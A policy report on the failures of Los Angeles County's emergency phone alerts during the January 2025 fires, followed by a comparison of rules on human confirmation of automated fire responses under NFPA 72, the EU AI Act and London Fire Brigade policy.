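At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, staff sent a warning about the Kenneth Fire in West Hills. They intended it only for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025). They had chosen the right zones, but the polygon marking them never reached IPAWS, and the alert went to the whole county. LAist's *LA County has some answers* reports that phones sounded in Long Beach and on Catalina Island.

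The message did not name a place, so people far from the fire couldn't tell from the text that it was not for them. LAist also reported that anyone who followed the link for details probably couldn't open the page.

Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, which should have stopped it from reaching more phones, and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

Human confirmation did not prevent the error, because the fault occurred after a person had approved the correct area. The software showed no sign of a problem until phones across the county sounded the alert.

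Another false alert woke people across the county at 4:24 a.m. on 10 January, and officials took nearly three hours to acknowledge the mistake. LAist found that the link in the alert led to information about the Palisades Fire, while Long Beach Post reports that officials had intended the alert for the Kenneth Fire area. In the following days, some phones also repeated old alerts, although IPAWS showed no active messages.

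The county said early on that these "echoes" occurred because mobile equipment had stored messages during power cuts and released them when the power came back. Garcia's investigators blamed overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers, and alerts that stayed active for a long time, and they ruled out downed towers. In its letter, the county counted only one message that went countywide by mistake, so it is unclear whether officials regard the 4:24 a.m. alert as an echo or a second error.

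### Software failure or network failure

Garcia's office and Genasys agree that the polygon was lost on its way to IPAWS, but they describe the cause differently. The office's announcement, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), attributes the false alert to a software failure, partly because the Genasys system did not warn staff that the polygon was missing. The full report is more tentative, using the words "is believed to be" about the cause, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Genasys suggested that a network disruption had stopped the polygon from uploading.

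Genasys replied that "this wasn't a software failure" and blamed poor connectivity and a lack of redundancy during a crisis. It pointed out that the same alert went to the right area on every other channel.

Genasys's explanation had changed over time. Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* reports that the head of Genasys, Richard Danforth, told shareholders in the first weeks after the fires that the polygon had somehow disappeared, that the system had then defaulted to the whole county, and that the company had been unable to reproduce the error. "Is it our software? I don't know," he said. Genasys had traced the problem to version 2 of its user interface by April, according to the county's letter, but was blaming the network by May.

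The last two explanations could both be partly right, for example if the interface failed to resend the polygon after a connection dropped. No public technical account appears to settle the matter. Even if the network lost the polygon, the software had a design fault, because it sent an alert with no area and without warning anyone.

Nobody has reproduced the error, so there is no direct way to test whether Genasys has fixed it. The county had sent dozens of alerts without incident that month. If the fault affected one alert in 50 (an assumed rate), the county would need to send about 150 more without a repeat to be 95% confident that the fault had become rarer. The county returned to Genasys on 30 January, after sending its alerts through the state's system for three weeks.

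### The late order in western Altadena

The Eaton Fire started in the foothills near Altadena on the evening of 7 January and killed 19 people. All but one died west of Lake Avenue, in a historically Black part of the town. Zones to the east received several alerts during the night, but the western side received no warning before its evacuation order.

The times below come from two 2026 Los Angeles Times articles, *Officials considered warning Altadena before Eaton fire, but no alert was sent* and *West Altadena rescue came nearly 4 hours before evacuations ordered*, and from the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026).

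| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:30 p.m., 7 January | An emergency management employee urges a phone alert about dangerous winds. The county does not send one. |
| About 6:20 p.m. | The Eaton Fire starts. |
| 11:38 p.m. | A deputy answers a fire-related 911 call in western Altadena. Deputies help a resident leave at about this time, and crews report a fire in the same area. |
| 2:18 a.m., 8 January | Commanders begin to arrange new evacuation orders. |
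| 3:25 a.m. | Western Altadena receives its order. |
| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue. |

Whether the order was late depends on what counts as the fire's arrival. Citygate Associates, a consultancy hired by the fire department, concluded in May 2026 that commanders had not delayed the order, which came almost two hours before the main front arrived. But the wind had been starting spot fires ahead of the front, so the front's arrival is the wrong deadline for residents whose streets were already burning. The Los Angeles Times article *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026) cites 911 calls, dispatch records and residents' accounts of fires and heavy smoke well before the order.

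California State Auditor Grant Parks used a stricter standard in a report on 1 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026), nine zones in western Altadena got no phone alert ordering residents to leave until the fire was within half a mile (0.8 km) of the group of zones or already inside it. A fire moving at 4 km/h covers half a mile in 12 minutes.

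The auditors found similar problems in the Palisades Fire, where phone alerts never reached three zones and reached five others late. In Mandeville Canyon, the alert arrived about 27 minutes after the fire, according to Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late*. The county disagreed with several of the findings, and the fire department called parts of the report inaccurate.

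No one knows how many of the 18 people would have survived with an earlier order. Nearly all the deaths were on the side of Lake Avenue that had no warning, which suggests that alerts mattered. But that side also had the worst fire damage, so more people would probably have died there even if both sides had received the same alerts.

### Where the hours went

Commanders took no action to evacuate the area for 160 minutes after the 911 call at 11:38 p.m., and then took another 67 minutes to get the evacuation order out.

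Citygate explains the first part by saying that commanders did not know where the fire was. High winds had grounded the aircraft that would normally have tracked it, and smoke and darkness hid much of it from the ground. The evacuation trigger lines described earlier would not have helped commanders without that information. Yet the 911 records show that deputies reported the rescue up their chain of command. Thomas Cova, who helped develop the trigger lines, told the Los Angeles Times that the delay was "staggering" and asked how commanders could not have known about the calls.

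The McChrystal Group, a consultancy that the county's elected supervisors hired to review the alerts, has also corrected one piece of evidence against the commanders. It originally reported that firefighters had suggested, shortly before midnight, evacuating the Altadena foothills. In a May 2026 amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*, the group explained that text messages from that time named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre and both already under evacuation orders. The correction does not affect the 911 records, and the messages neither confirm nor rule out the suggestion about Altadena.

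The second part of the delay came partly from relaying each decision through several people. According to McChrystal's findings, summarised in the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), fire and sheriff's officials first identified an area, then the representative at the command post phoned or texted a colleague at the operations centre. That colleague updated the software and triggered the alert. This took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the previous system.

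If the western Altadena order took 20 to 30 minutes to pass through that chain, the other 37 to 47 minutes were spent on something else, such as checking where the fire was. State auditors describe a case consistent with this, though it may not be the same one. The fire department took more than 40 minutes to confirm a fire's location, and an Altadena alert went out more than an hour after the department learned of a possible threat.

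Faster software would have made little difference, because removing the whole 20- to 30-minute chain would have cut the time between the 911 call and the evacuation order from 227 minutes to about 200.

Genasys claims a much larger improvement, saying the average time from an evacuation request to the alert fell from 40–60 minutes to 6. However, one of its executives had earlier said that alerts took an average of 5½ minutes to reach phones after the county sent them. If the 6-minute figure also covers only that step, Genasys is comparing part of the new process with all of the old one, which would explain why McChrystal's figure is several times higher.

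The county had signed the expanded Genasys contract in November, and only four staff members had training on the software when the fires began. Its Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees for a county of 10 million people. However, according to the county's summary of the review, the gap in the move to the new software did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires. Poor preparation is common elsewhere too. ProPublica looked at official reviews of 11 major disasters and found that nine identified a lack of training or planning in sending alerts as a key problem.

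### Why the county's review left out the false alert

McChrystal's review does not mention the false alert of 9 January. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports two reasons for the omission. One county official indicated that the alert concerned the Kenneth Fire, while the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The county officially answered that Garcia's report had already dealt with the alert.

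Neither reason is convincing. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers 31 December to 23 January and includes the county's alert systems. The false alert went out on one of those systems, to people in both fire areas. Garcia's report had also suggested that McChrystal investigate Genasys's explanation, including how a network disruption could have happened. No published review has independently tested that explanation.

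County agencies saw a draft of the review before publication. A spokeswoman for Supervisor Kathryn Barger said the county had made no substantive changes to the review's findings.

### Safeguards against each failure

The false alert and the late alert in western Altadena had different causes, so a check that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent the other. Software sent the false alert to the wrong people within minutes, while people held back the right message to western Altadena for hours.

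After the false alert, Genasys added a prompt that tells staff when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This would help if someone forgot to choose an area, but in January staff had chosen the right one, so a check made before the polygon disappeared would have found nothing wrong. A better check would compare the area IPAWS received with the area staff selected, and hold the alert if they differed. Genasys says it now checks that location data match before any alert goes out, which may be the same safeguard.

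The system could also block any alert that has no target area, regardless of why the polygon was lost. In January, the system defaulted to the whole county when the area was missing, which was the most disruptive option available. With a block, people near the fire would receive no alert until staff noticed the error and tried again, so the software would have to make the failure obvious.

Suppose a second attempt takes three minutes, and sending the alert countywide instead would take five minutes from each of 10 million people. At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $33 million, which equals about three deaths at the $10 million per death used earlier. Holding the alert is therefore better unless a three-minute delay would kill more than three people on average. The loss of trust after a false alarm strengthens the case for holding it.

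These checks would not have sped up the order for western Altadena, but even a 30-second check would have added little to the 227 minutes.

Pre-approved orders or warnings, like those suggested earlier for fires that start inside a trigger line, would have addressed the late alert more directly. Under a hypothetical rule with a timed veto, a 911 report of a burning building in a zone with no warning would trigger one automatically unless a commander objected within 10 minutes. If this rule had applied to the 11:38 p.m. call and no commander had objected, the warning would have gone out at 11:48 p.m., more than three and a half hours before the order.

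Such a rule would also produce false warnings, especially on a windy night when many people call about smoke. False warnings would be less harmful than false evacuation orders because a warning only tells people to get ready, though some would leave anyway and add to the traffic. Requiring two calls from different addresses would reduce false warnings but could delay the warning on a street where most people are asleep.

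Officials listed one zone in the middle of Altadena as under an evacuation order, but its residents never received the order on their phones. The county told the auditors that a "system issue" was responsible.

A check after sending could detect both this failure and the false alert. After 9 January, the county used an independent tracker run by the broadcaster PBS to confirm that no alerts were still active. Software could compare such a tracker with the list of zones ordered to evacuate every minute, and notify staff when a zone had received no alert or an alert covered far too large an area. It would detect a false alert only after phones had sounded, but a correction could go out in less than 20 minutes.

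### Changes and open investigations in 2026

When the fire department orders a zone to evacuate, it now also issues warnings for every adjacent zone, without a separate decision for each. Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, describes this and other county changes up to August. If the zones just east of Lake Avenue were under orders on the night of the Eaton Fire, this policy would have put the zones across the road under a warning. It would not have covered places farther west until zones next to them were ordered to evacuate. The policy also produces more warnings, since an order for a zone with six neighbours can lead to six of them.

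Staff now practise sending alerts every month, and the county's 2026–27 budget adds 44 emergency management posts. McChrystal also recommended removing unnecessary hand-offs and letting the representative at the command post directly start changes to zones. The new evacuation procedures were still in draft in August.

Because a lack of information delayed the order, the fire department is testing OroraTech, a service that uses AI to find hotspots in data from more than 25 satellites. It could help when aircraft can't fly, if it delivers images often enough and can pick out small spot fires among burning streets. The fire and sheriff's departments may not have compatible dispatch systems for sharing data until 2028. Until then, a deputy's report of a rescue may still have to reach fire commanders by radio or phone.

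Officials have also reconsidered television and radio alerts, which the county did not use for evacuation orders in either fire. They told state auditors that these broadcasts can't target a small area and might cause mass confusion or panic. The county is now working with local broadcasters on new procedures.

The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil rights investigation in February 2026 into whether western Altadena received worse treatment than other areas. As of May, it was unclear when he would finish. State auditors reported in December that agencies had still not carried out several recommendations from earlier reviews.

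Federal changes have been slow as well. Garcia's office complained in 2025 that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had not fully implemented certification for outside software providers such as Genasys, five years after Congress had demanded improvements to IPAWS. The Federal Communications Commission gave mobile companies until December 2026 to link alerts to a map that shows both the emergency and the user's position. Such a map would help people near the edge of an evacuation zone, but it would have been less useful on 9 January because it relies on the alert's polygon, which went missing that day.

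## Laws and codes on who must confirm an alarm

In Los Angeles County, a person had to approve every evacuation alert. Whether anyone has to approve other automatic responses depends on the country, the building and sometimes the time of day. Under the main US fire alarm code, staff can have a few minutes to check an alarm before it sounds throughout a building, but it sounds anyway if nobody responds. By contrast, London's fire brigade no longer sends engines to many automatic alarms unless a person also reports a fire. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some fire systems from December 2027.

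### A three-minute check before the alarm sounds

NFPA 72, the US National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, normally requires a building's alarm to sound within 10 seconds of a detector activating, according to NFPA Journal (2022). The code allows sprinkler systems up to 100 seconds from the first flow of water, to rule out nuisance alarms.

An option called the positive alarm sequence allows a longer delay. Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* gives the time limits:

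1. A detector activates and the control panel alerts staff, but the building alarm stays silent.
2. Someone must acknowledge the signal at the panel within 15 seconds, or the alarm sounds.
3. Trained staff then have 180 seconds to investigate and, if there is no fire, reset the panel.
4. If they do not reset it in time, the alarm sounds.

If a second detector activates during the investigation, the alarm sounds immediately. The building's owner also needs a detailed response plan and approval from the "authority having jurisdiction", usually the local fire official.

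This is a timed veto, so an empty control room delays the alarm by only 15 seconds. NFPA 72 also allows a presignal feature, in which the alarm first sounds only where staff are on duty, and a person normally has to trigger the general alarm. Because this feature relies on human confirmation, it is more dangerous than the timed veto if the person on duty has left the room.

The positive alarm sequence can delay the building alarm by up to 195 seconds. If a detector activated 30 seconds into the fastest of the Canadian room fires described earlier and staff used all of that time, the alarm would sound 43 seconds after flashover. A fire growing that fast would often trigger a second detector and end the delay, but it might not if it were behind a closed door in a room with only one detector.

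For an office, the delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose 1% of alarms are real and a false alarm costs $25,000 in lost time and trust, as in the earlier example of 500 office workers. Sounding the alarm at once is then better only if waiting would do at least about $2.5 million of harm in a real fire, which is 99 times the cost of a false alarm. At $10 million per death, that is one extra death in every four real fires. If half of the alarms were real, the threshold would fall to $25,000 and there would be little case for waiting.

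Dust from building work could trigger two neighbouring detectors and end the investigation early, but this would only cause an ordinary false alarm. The same rule would be riskier if it were used to release gas.

### Approval of video fire detectors

NFPA 72 accepts cameras as fire detectors. In video image detection, software checks camera images for flame or smoke, and Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* notes that this method can be used in large spaces. The 2025 edition of the code added a separate category, the thermal image fire detector. Electrical Contractor's *The Winds of Code Change* quotes the definition, which covers devices that use a far-infrared camera to find overheated combustible material. Such a device may raise an alarm when something is dangerously hot but not yet burning, so a person checking the alarm should not dismiss it just because there are no flames.

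The international standard for video detectors, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024), also known as ISO 7240-29, sets requirements and tests for detectors that use visible light in and around buildings. For other types, including thermal cameras, it offers only guidance. It also excludes special features for which it defines no test. A manufacturer could therefore sell a camera that meets the standard for detecting smoke but has an untested feature advertised as recognising steam or forklift exhaust.

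Testing a camera is harder than testing an ordinary smoke detector. A laboratory can put a smoke detector in a chamber and measure how much smoke triggers it, but a camera's response also depends on distance, lighting and whatever is behind the smoke. *Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* (2021), from Britain's Fire Industry Association, describes a research project to develop repeatable tests. ISO had published the first version of its specification four years earlier.

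Laboratory tests of this kind treat a learned model like any other detector, measuring whether it responds to the test fires regardless of its training data. This is reasonable, but good results on a few test fires don't show how often the detector would mistake a particular warehouse's steam, sunlight or welding for fire. Certification can also miss rare faults, as it did with the control panel in Idaho that released carbon dioxide when the power failed.

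Approval applies to the version the laboratory tested. If the developer retrains the model, its errors may change even though the camera looks the same. NFPA 72 requires functional tests after software changes to a fire alarm system, and its newer cybersecurity material covers how technicians apply updates, according to ESA's *Codes and Standards Are Changing for 2024 and 2025*. These measures can show that the update came from the right source and that the alarm still works, but they are not designed to detect whether the new model misses more fires or raises more false alarms.

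An operator could measure the new version's false-alarm rate by running it alongside the old one with its alarms disconnected. To be 95% confident that the new version raises less than one false alarm per camera per year, the operator would need about three camera-years without a false alarm. With 20 cameras, that would take about 55 days, if the cameras' errors were independent. Each further retraining would restart the count. Measuring missed fires would be harder because few warehouses have enough real fires.

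### Fire systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which can be sold but must meet standards for accuracy, data and human oversight. A fire system can count as high-risk either as a safety component of certain regulated products or because Annex III of the Act lists its use.

The product route covers AI in goods such as lifts, pressure equipment and radio equipment, if the law requires an outside body to assess them. It probably leaves out most fire detectors, because manufacturers usually sell these under EU construction products law, which the Act does not list. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes assessments required only for risks such as radio interference, so a wireless detector would not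 become high-risk merely because its radio needed an outside assessment.

The Annex III route covers two uses that matter for fire. The first is safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory note in the law reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives "fire alarm controlling systems in cloud computing centres" as an example of such a component. The second is systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or decide which incident gets help first.

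The examples below come mainly from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft is not binding, and the Commission published it for consultation in May, before the July amendment.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI fire alarm control in a cloud centre whose operator a government has designated as critical | Yes | Directly protects people and the building |
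| The same system in a cloud centre whose operator is not designated | Not under this heading | Operator is not a designated critical entity |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant that only detects problems | No | Cannot intervene |
| Wildfire system that sends crews or clearly recommends where to put them | Yes | Helps decide when and where to dispatch |
| Wildfire spread model with no link to dispatch | No | General forecasting |
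| Tool that interprets wildfire risk before a likely emergency, so that a commander can position crews | Listed, but exempt | Only prepares for a decision that people make |

The draft is not entirely consistent in how it separates detection from action. Elsewhere in it, the European Commission counts monitoring and detecting dangerous situations as a safety function if this directly protects the infrastructure. By that definition, a camera that only detects fire could be high-risk, yet the draft does not classify the patrol robot as high-risk. The difference may be whether anything else would detect the danger, because the Commission also considers backup systems when deciding whether a component is essential to safety.

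Human approval alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The wildfire system that recommends where to send crews is high-risk even though staff make the final decision. A commander also approves the results of the tool for positioning crews in advance, but that tool is exempt because its task is preparatory. Developers can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several modules, since regulators would assess the combined purpose.

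California's camera software would be a borderline case if a European fire service used it. It would probably fall outside the dispatch category if it only reported the location of smoke, but probably inside if it recommended how many engines to send.

Some of the most consequential uses do not clearly fit the list. For example, software that recommends which neighbourhoods to evacuate but assigns no crews may not count as dispatching an emergency service. The Act also covers only AI, so it would probably not apply to the Hong Kong tunnel signs, which follow rules that people wrote. A wrong arrow is just as dangerous whether a learned model or a fixed rule chose it.

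### What the Act means by human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the final text, counts five things that the design must enable the person in charge to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems.
- Remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.
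- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has decided.
- Intervene or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. The Act does require such approval for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for fire, which leaves room for a timed veto or even full automation, provided that someone can oversee the system effectively.

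The power to stop a system helps only if there is enough time to use it. An abort button as slow to take effect as those at Eglin might satisfy the wording of Article 14 while offering little protection. The power to reverse a decision has the same limit, because a gas release can't be undone.

The warning about over-reliance covers only one of the mistakes an operator can make. When 99 out of 100 alarms are false, operators are more likely to get used to dismissing them all. A system could reduce both problems by showing how often similar alarms have been real and by occasionally testing staff with recorded fires. It would have to label the tests clearly afterwards so that they did not add to the false alarms.

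### When the Act's requirements begin

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, Article 14 is therefore not yet in force for any fire system. The dates in the European Parliament and Council regulation are now:

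- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch.
- **2 August 2028** for safety components of regulated products. AI in machinery, which might include a firefighting robot, will follow separate rules due by the same date.
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market before the requirements began.

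The last date matters for fire services because many are public bodies. A dispatch system that a fire service buys in 2027 could run for almost three years before it has to comply. Private operators have no such deadline. If a company puts a fire alarm controller on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. If retraining a vision model counts as a significant change, many camera systems could have to comply sooner.

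### London's rule for automatic alarms

Since 29 October 2024, the London Fire Brigade has not attended automatic fire alarms in most non-residential buildings between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. unless a person also calls to report a fire. It attends all automatic alarms outside those hours. It also attends alarms at any hour in homes, hotels, schools, nurseries, hospitals, care homes, prisons, listed heritage sites and other exempt buildings.

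London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) reports that crews attended about 52,000 false alarms from automatic systems in the year to March 2024, and that fewer than 1% of automatic alarms signalled a real fire. The brigade blames poor design and maintenance, dust in detectors, and steam. It plans to use the time saved by attending fewer false alarms for training and fire prevention, and says almost all other UK fire services already have policies to reduce attendance.

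These figures imply at most about 525 real fires a year among the automatic alarms. The policy affects only some of these fires, because the 52,000 false alarms appear to include alarms from homes and hospitals and alarms at night. Aviva's *New London Fire Brigade Policy on Automatic Fire Alarms* applies the 99% figure to commercial premises specifically, but the brigade's announcement does not. A figure for daytime alarms in the affected buildings would be a better basis for judging the policy.

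Suppose that sending a crew costs £500 and that, going by the brigade's figure, about 1% of alarms are real fires. Sending a crew without waiting for a call is then worthwhile only if the wait would add more than £49,500 of damage in a real fire. In a busy office, someone can usually find the fire and phone within a few minutes, so waiting may well do less damage than that. The exemptions fit this reasoning because they mostly protect sleeping or vulnerable people and buildings that would be hard to replace.

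The policy is weakest in an empty building during the day, such as an office on a Sunday afternoon. The detector works, but nobody is there to confirm the fire, so the brigade might not come until a passer-by notices smoke. A rule based on occupancy would fit the risk better than one based on time of day, but the brigade would need reliable information from thousands of businesses.

People may also wait too long to call if they think they need proof. The BBC's *London firefighters halt automatic alarm callouts* describes the condition as being told that a fire is "definitely happening". The brigade's own wording requires only that a person call to report a fire. Someone who smells smoke behind a locked door should call without waiting to see flames.

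Insurers have mostly responded with practical advice. In FIA's *London businesses urged to reassess fire safety protocols*, AXA Commercial advises companies to update their fire risk assessments and staff training. This shifts some of the checking of alarms from firefighters to employees, who may have less training and no protective equipment.

### One warehouse under three sets of rules

Suppose a warehouse has a camera system that can unlock its exit doors, call the fire brigade and release fire-suppression gas. Comparing the three sets of rules for this warehouse shows which actions each one covers, although no real warehouse would be subject to all three.

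| Action | NFPA 72, United States | EU AI Act | London Fire Brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock exit doors | Automatic; no person has to approve | Not high-risk in an ordinary warehouse | Not covered |
| Call the brigade | Automatic, subject to any approved delay | Raising an alert is not normally dispatching | By day, a person must also report a fire |
| Release gas | Automatic release allowed; other codes add safeguards | High-risk only in designated critical infrastructure | Not covered |

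A fire alarm should usually unlock the doors at once, because unlocking is easy to reverse and people can die if an exit is locked. NFPA 72 has a chapter on the links between a fire alarm and the equipment it controls (described in Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat*, 2025), while building codes determine which doors must open. None of the three sets of rules covers a thief who holds a lighter in front of the camera to get the warehouse doors unlocked. Letting the doors open only from the inside would prevent most of this risk without trapping anyone.

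At noon in London, a worker would have to check the alarm and phone the brigade, but at 9 p.m. the automatic alarm would be enough. A security guard in another city who saw flames on the camera would seem to count as a person reporting a fire, and could make the call when the building is empty. It is less clear whether the guard should call only because the software drew a red box, since the guard would then just be passing on the automatic alarm. Using a synthetic voice to phone the emergency number would defeat the purpose of requiring a person to confirm the alarm.

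**Releasing the gas.** None of the three requires a person to confirm the fire before the gas is released, even though this is the only one of these actions that could kill someone by itself. If the building were a cloud computing centre with a designated operator, the AI Act would require human oversight from December 2027, but not necessarily approval before each release. Suppression codes add safeguards such as the warnings and delays described earlier.

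A designer who follows each rule separately could still create a new danger. Suppose the positive alarm sequence gives staff 180 seconds to investigate, but the gas system releases its gas 30 seconds after the camera detects a fire. Someone sent to check the alarm could then be in the room when that happens. The gas system should stay on hold until the person has left, and the designer has to decide in advance what happens if that person never reports back.
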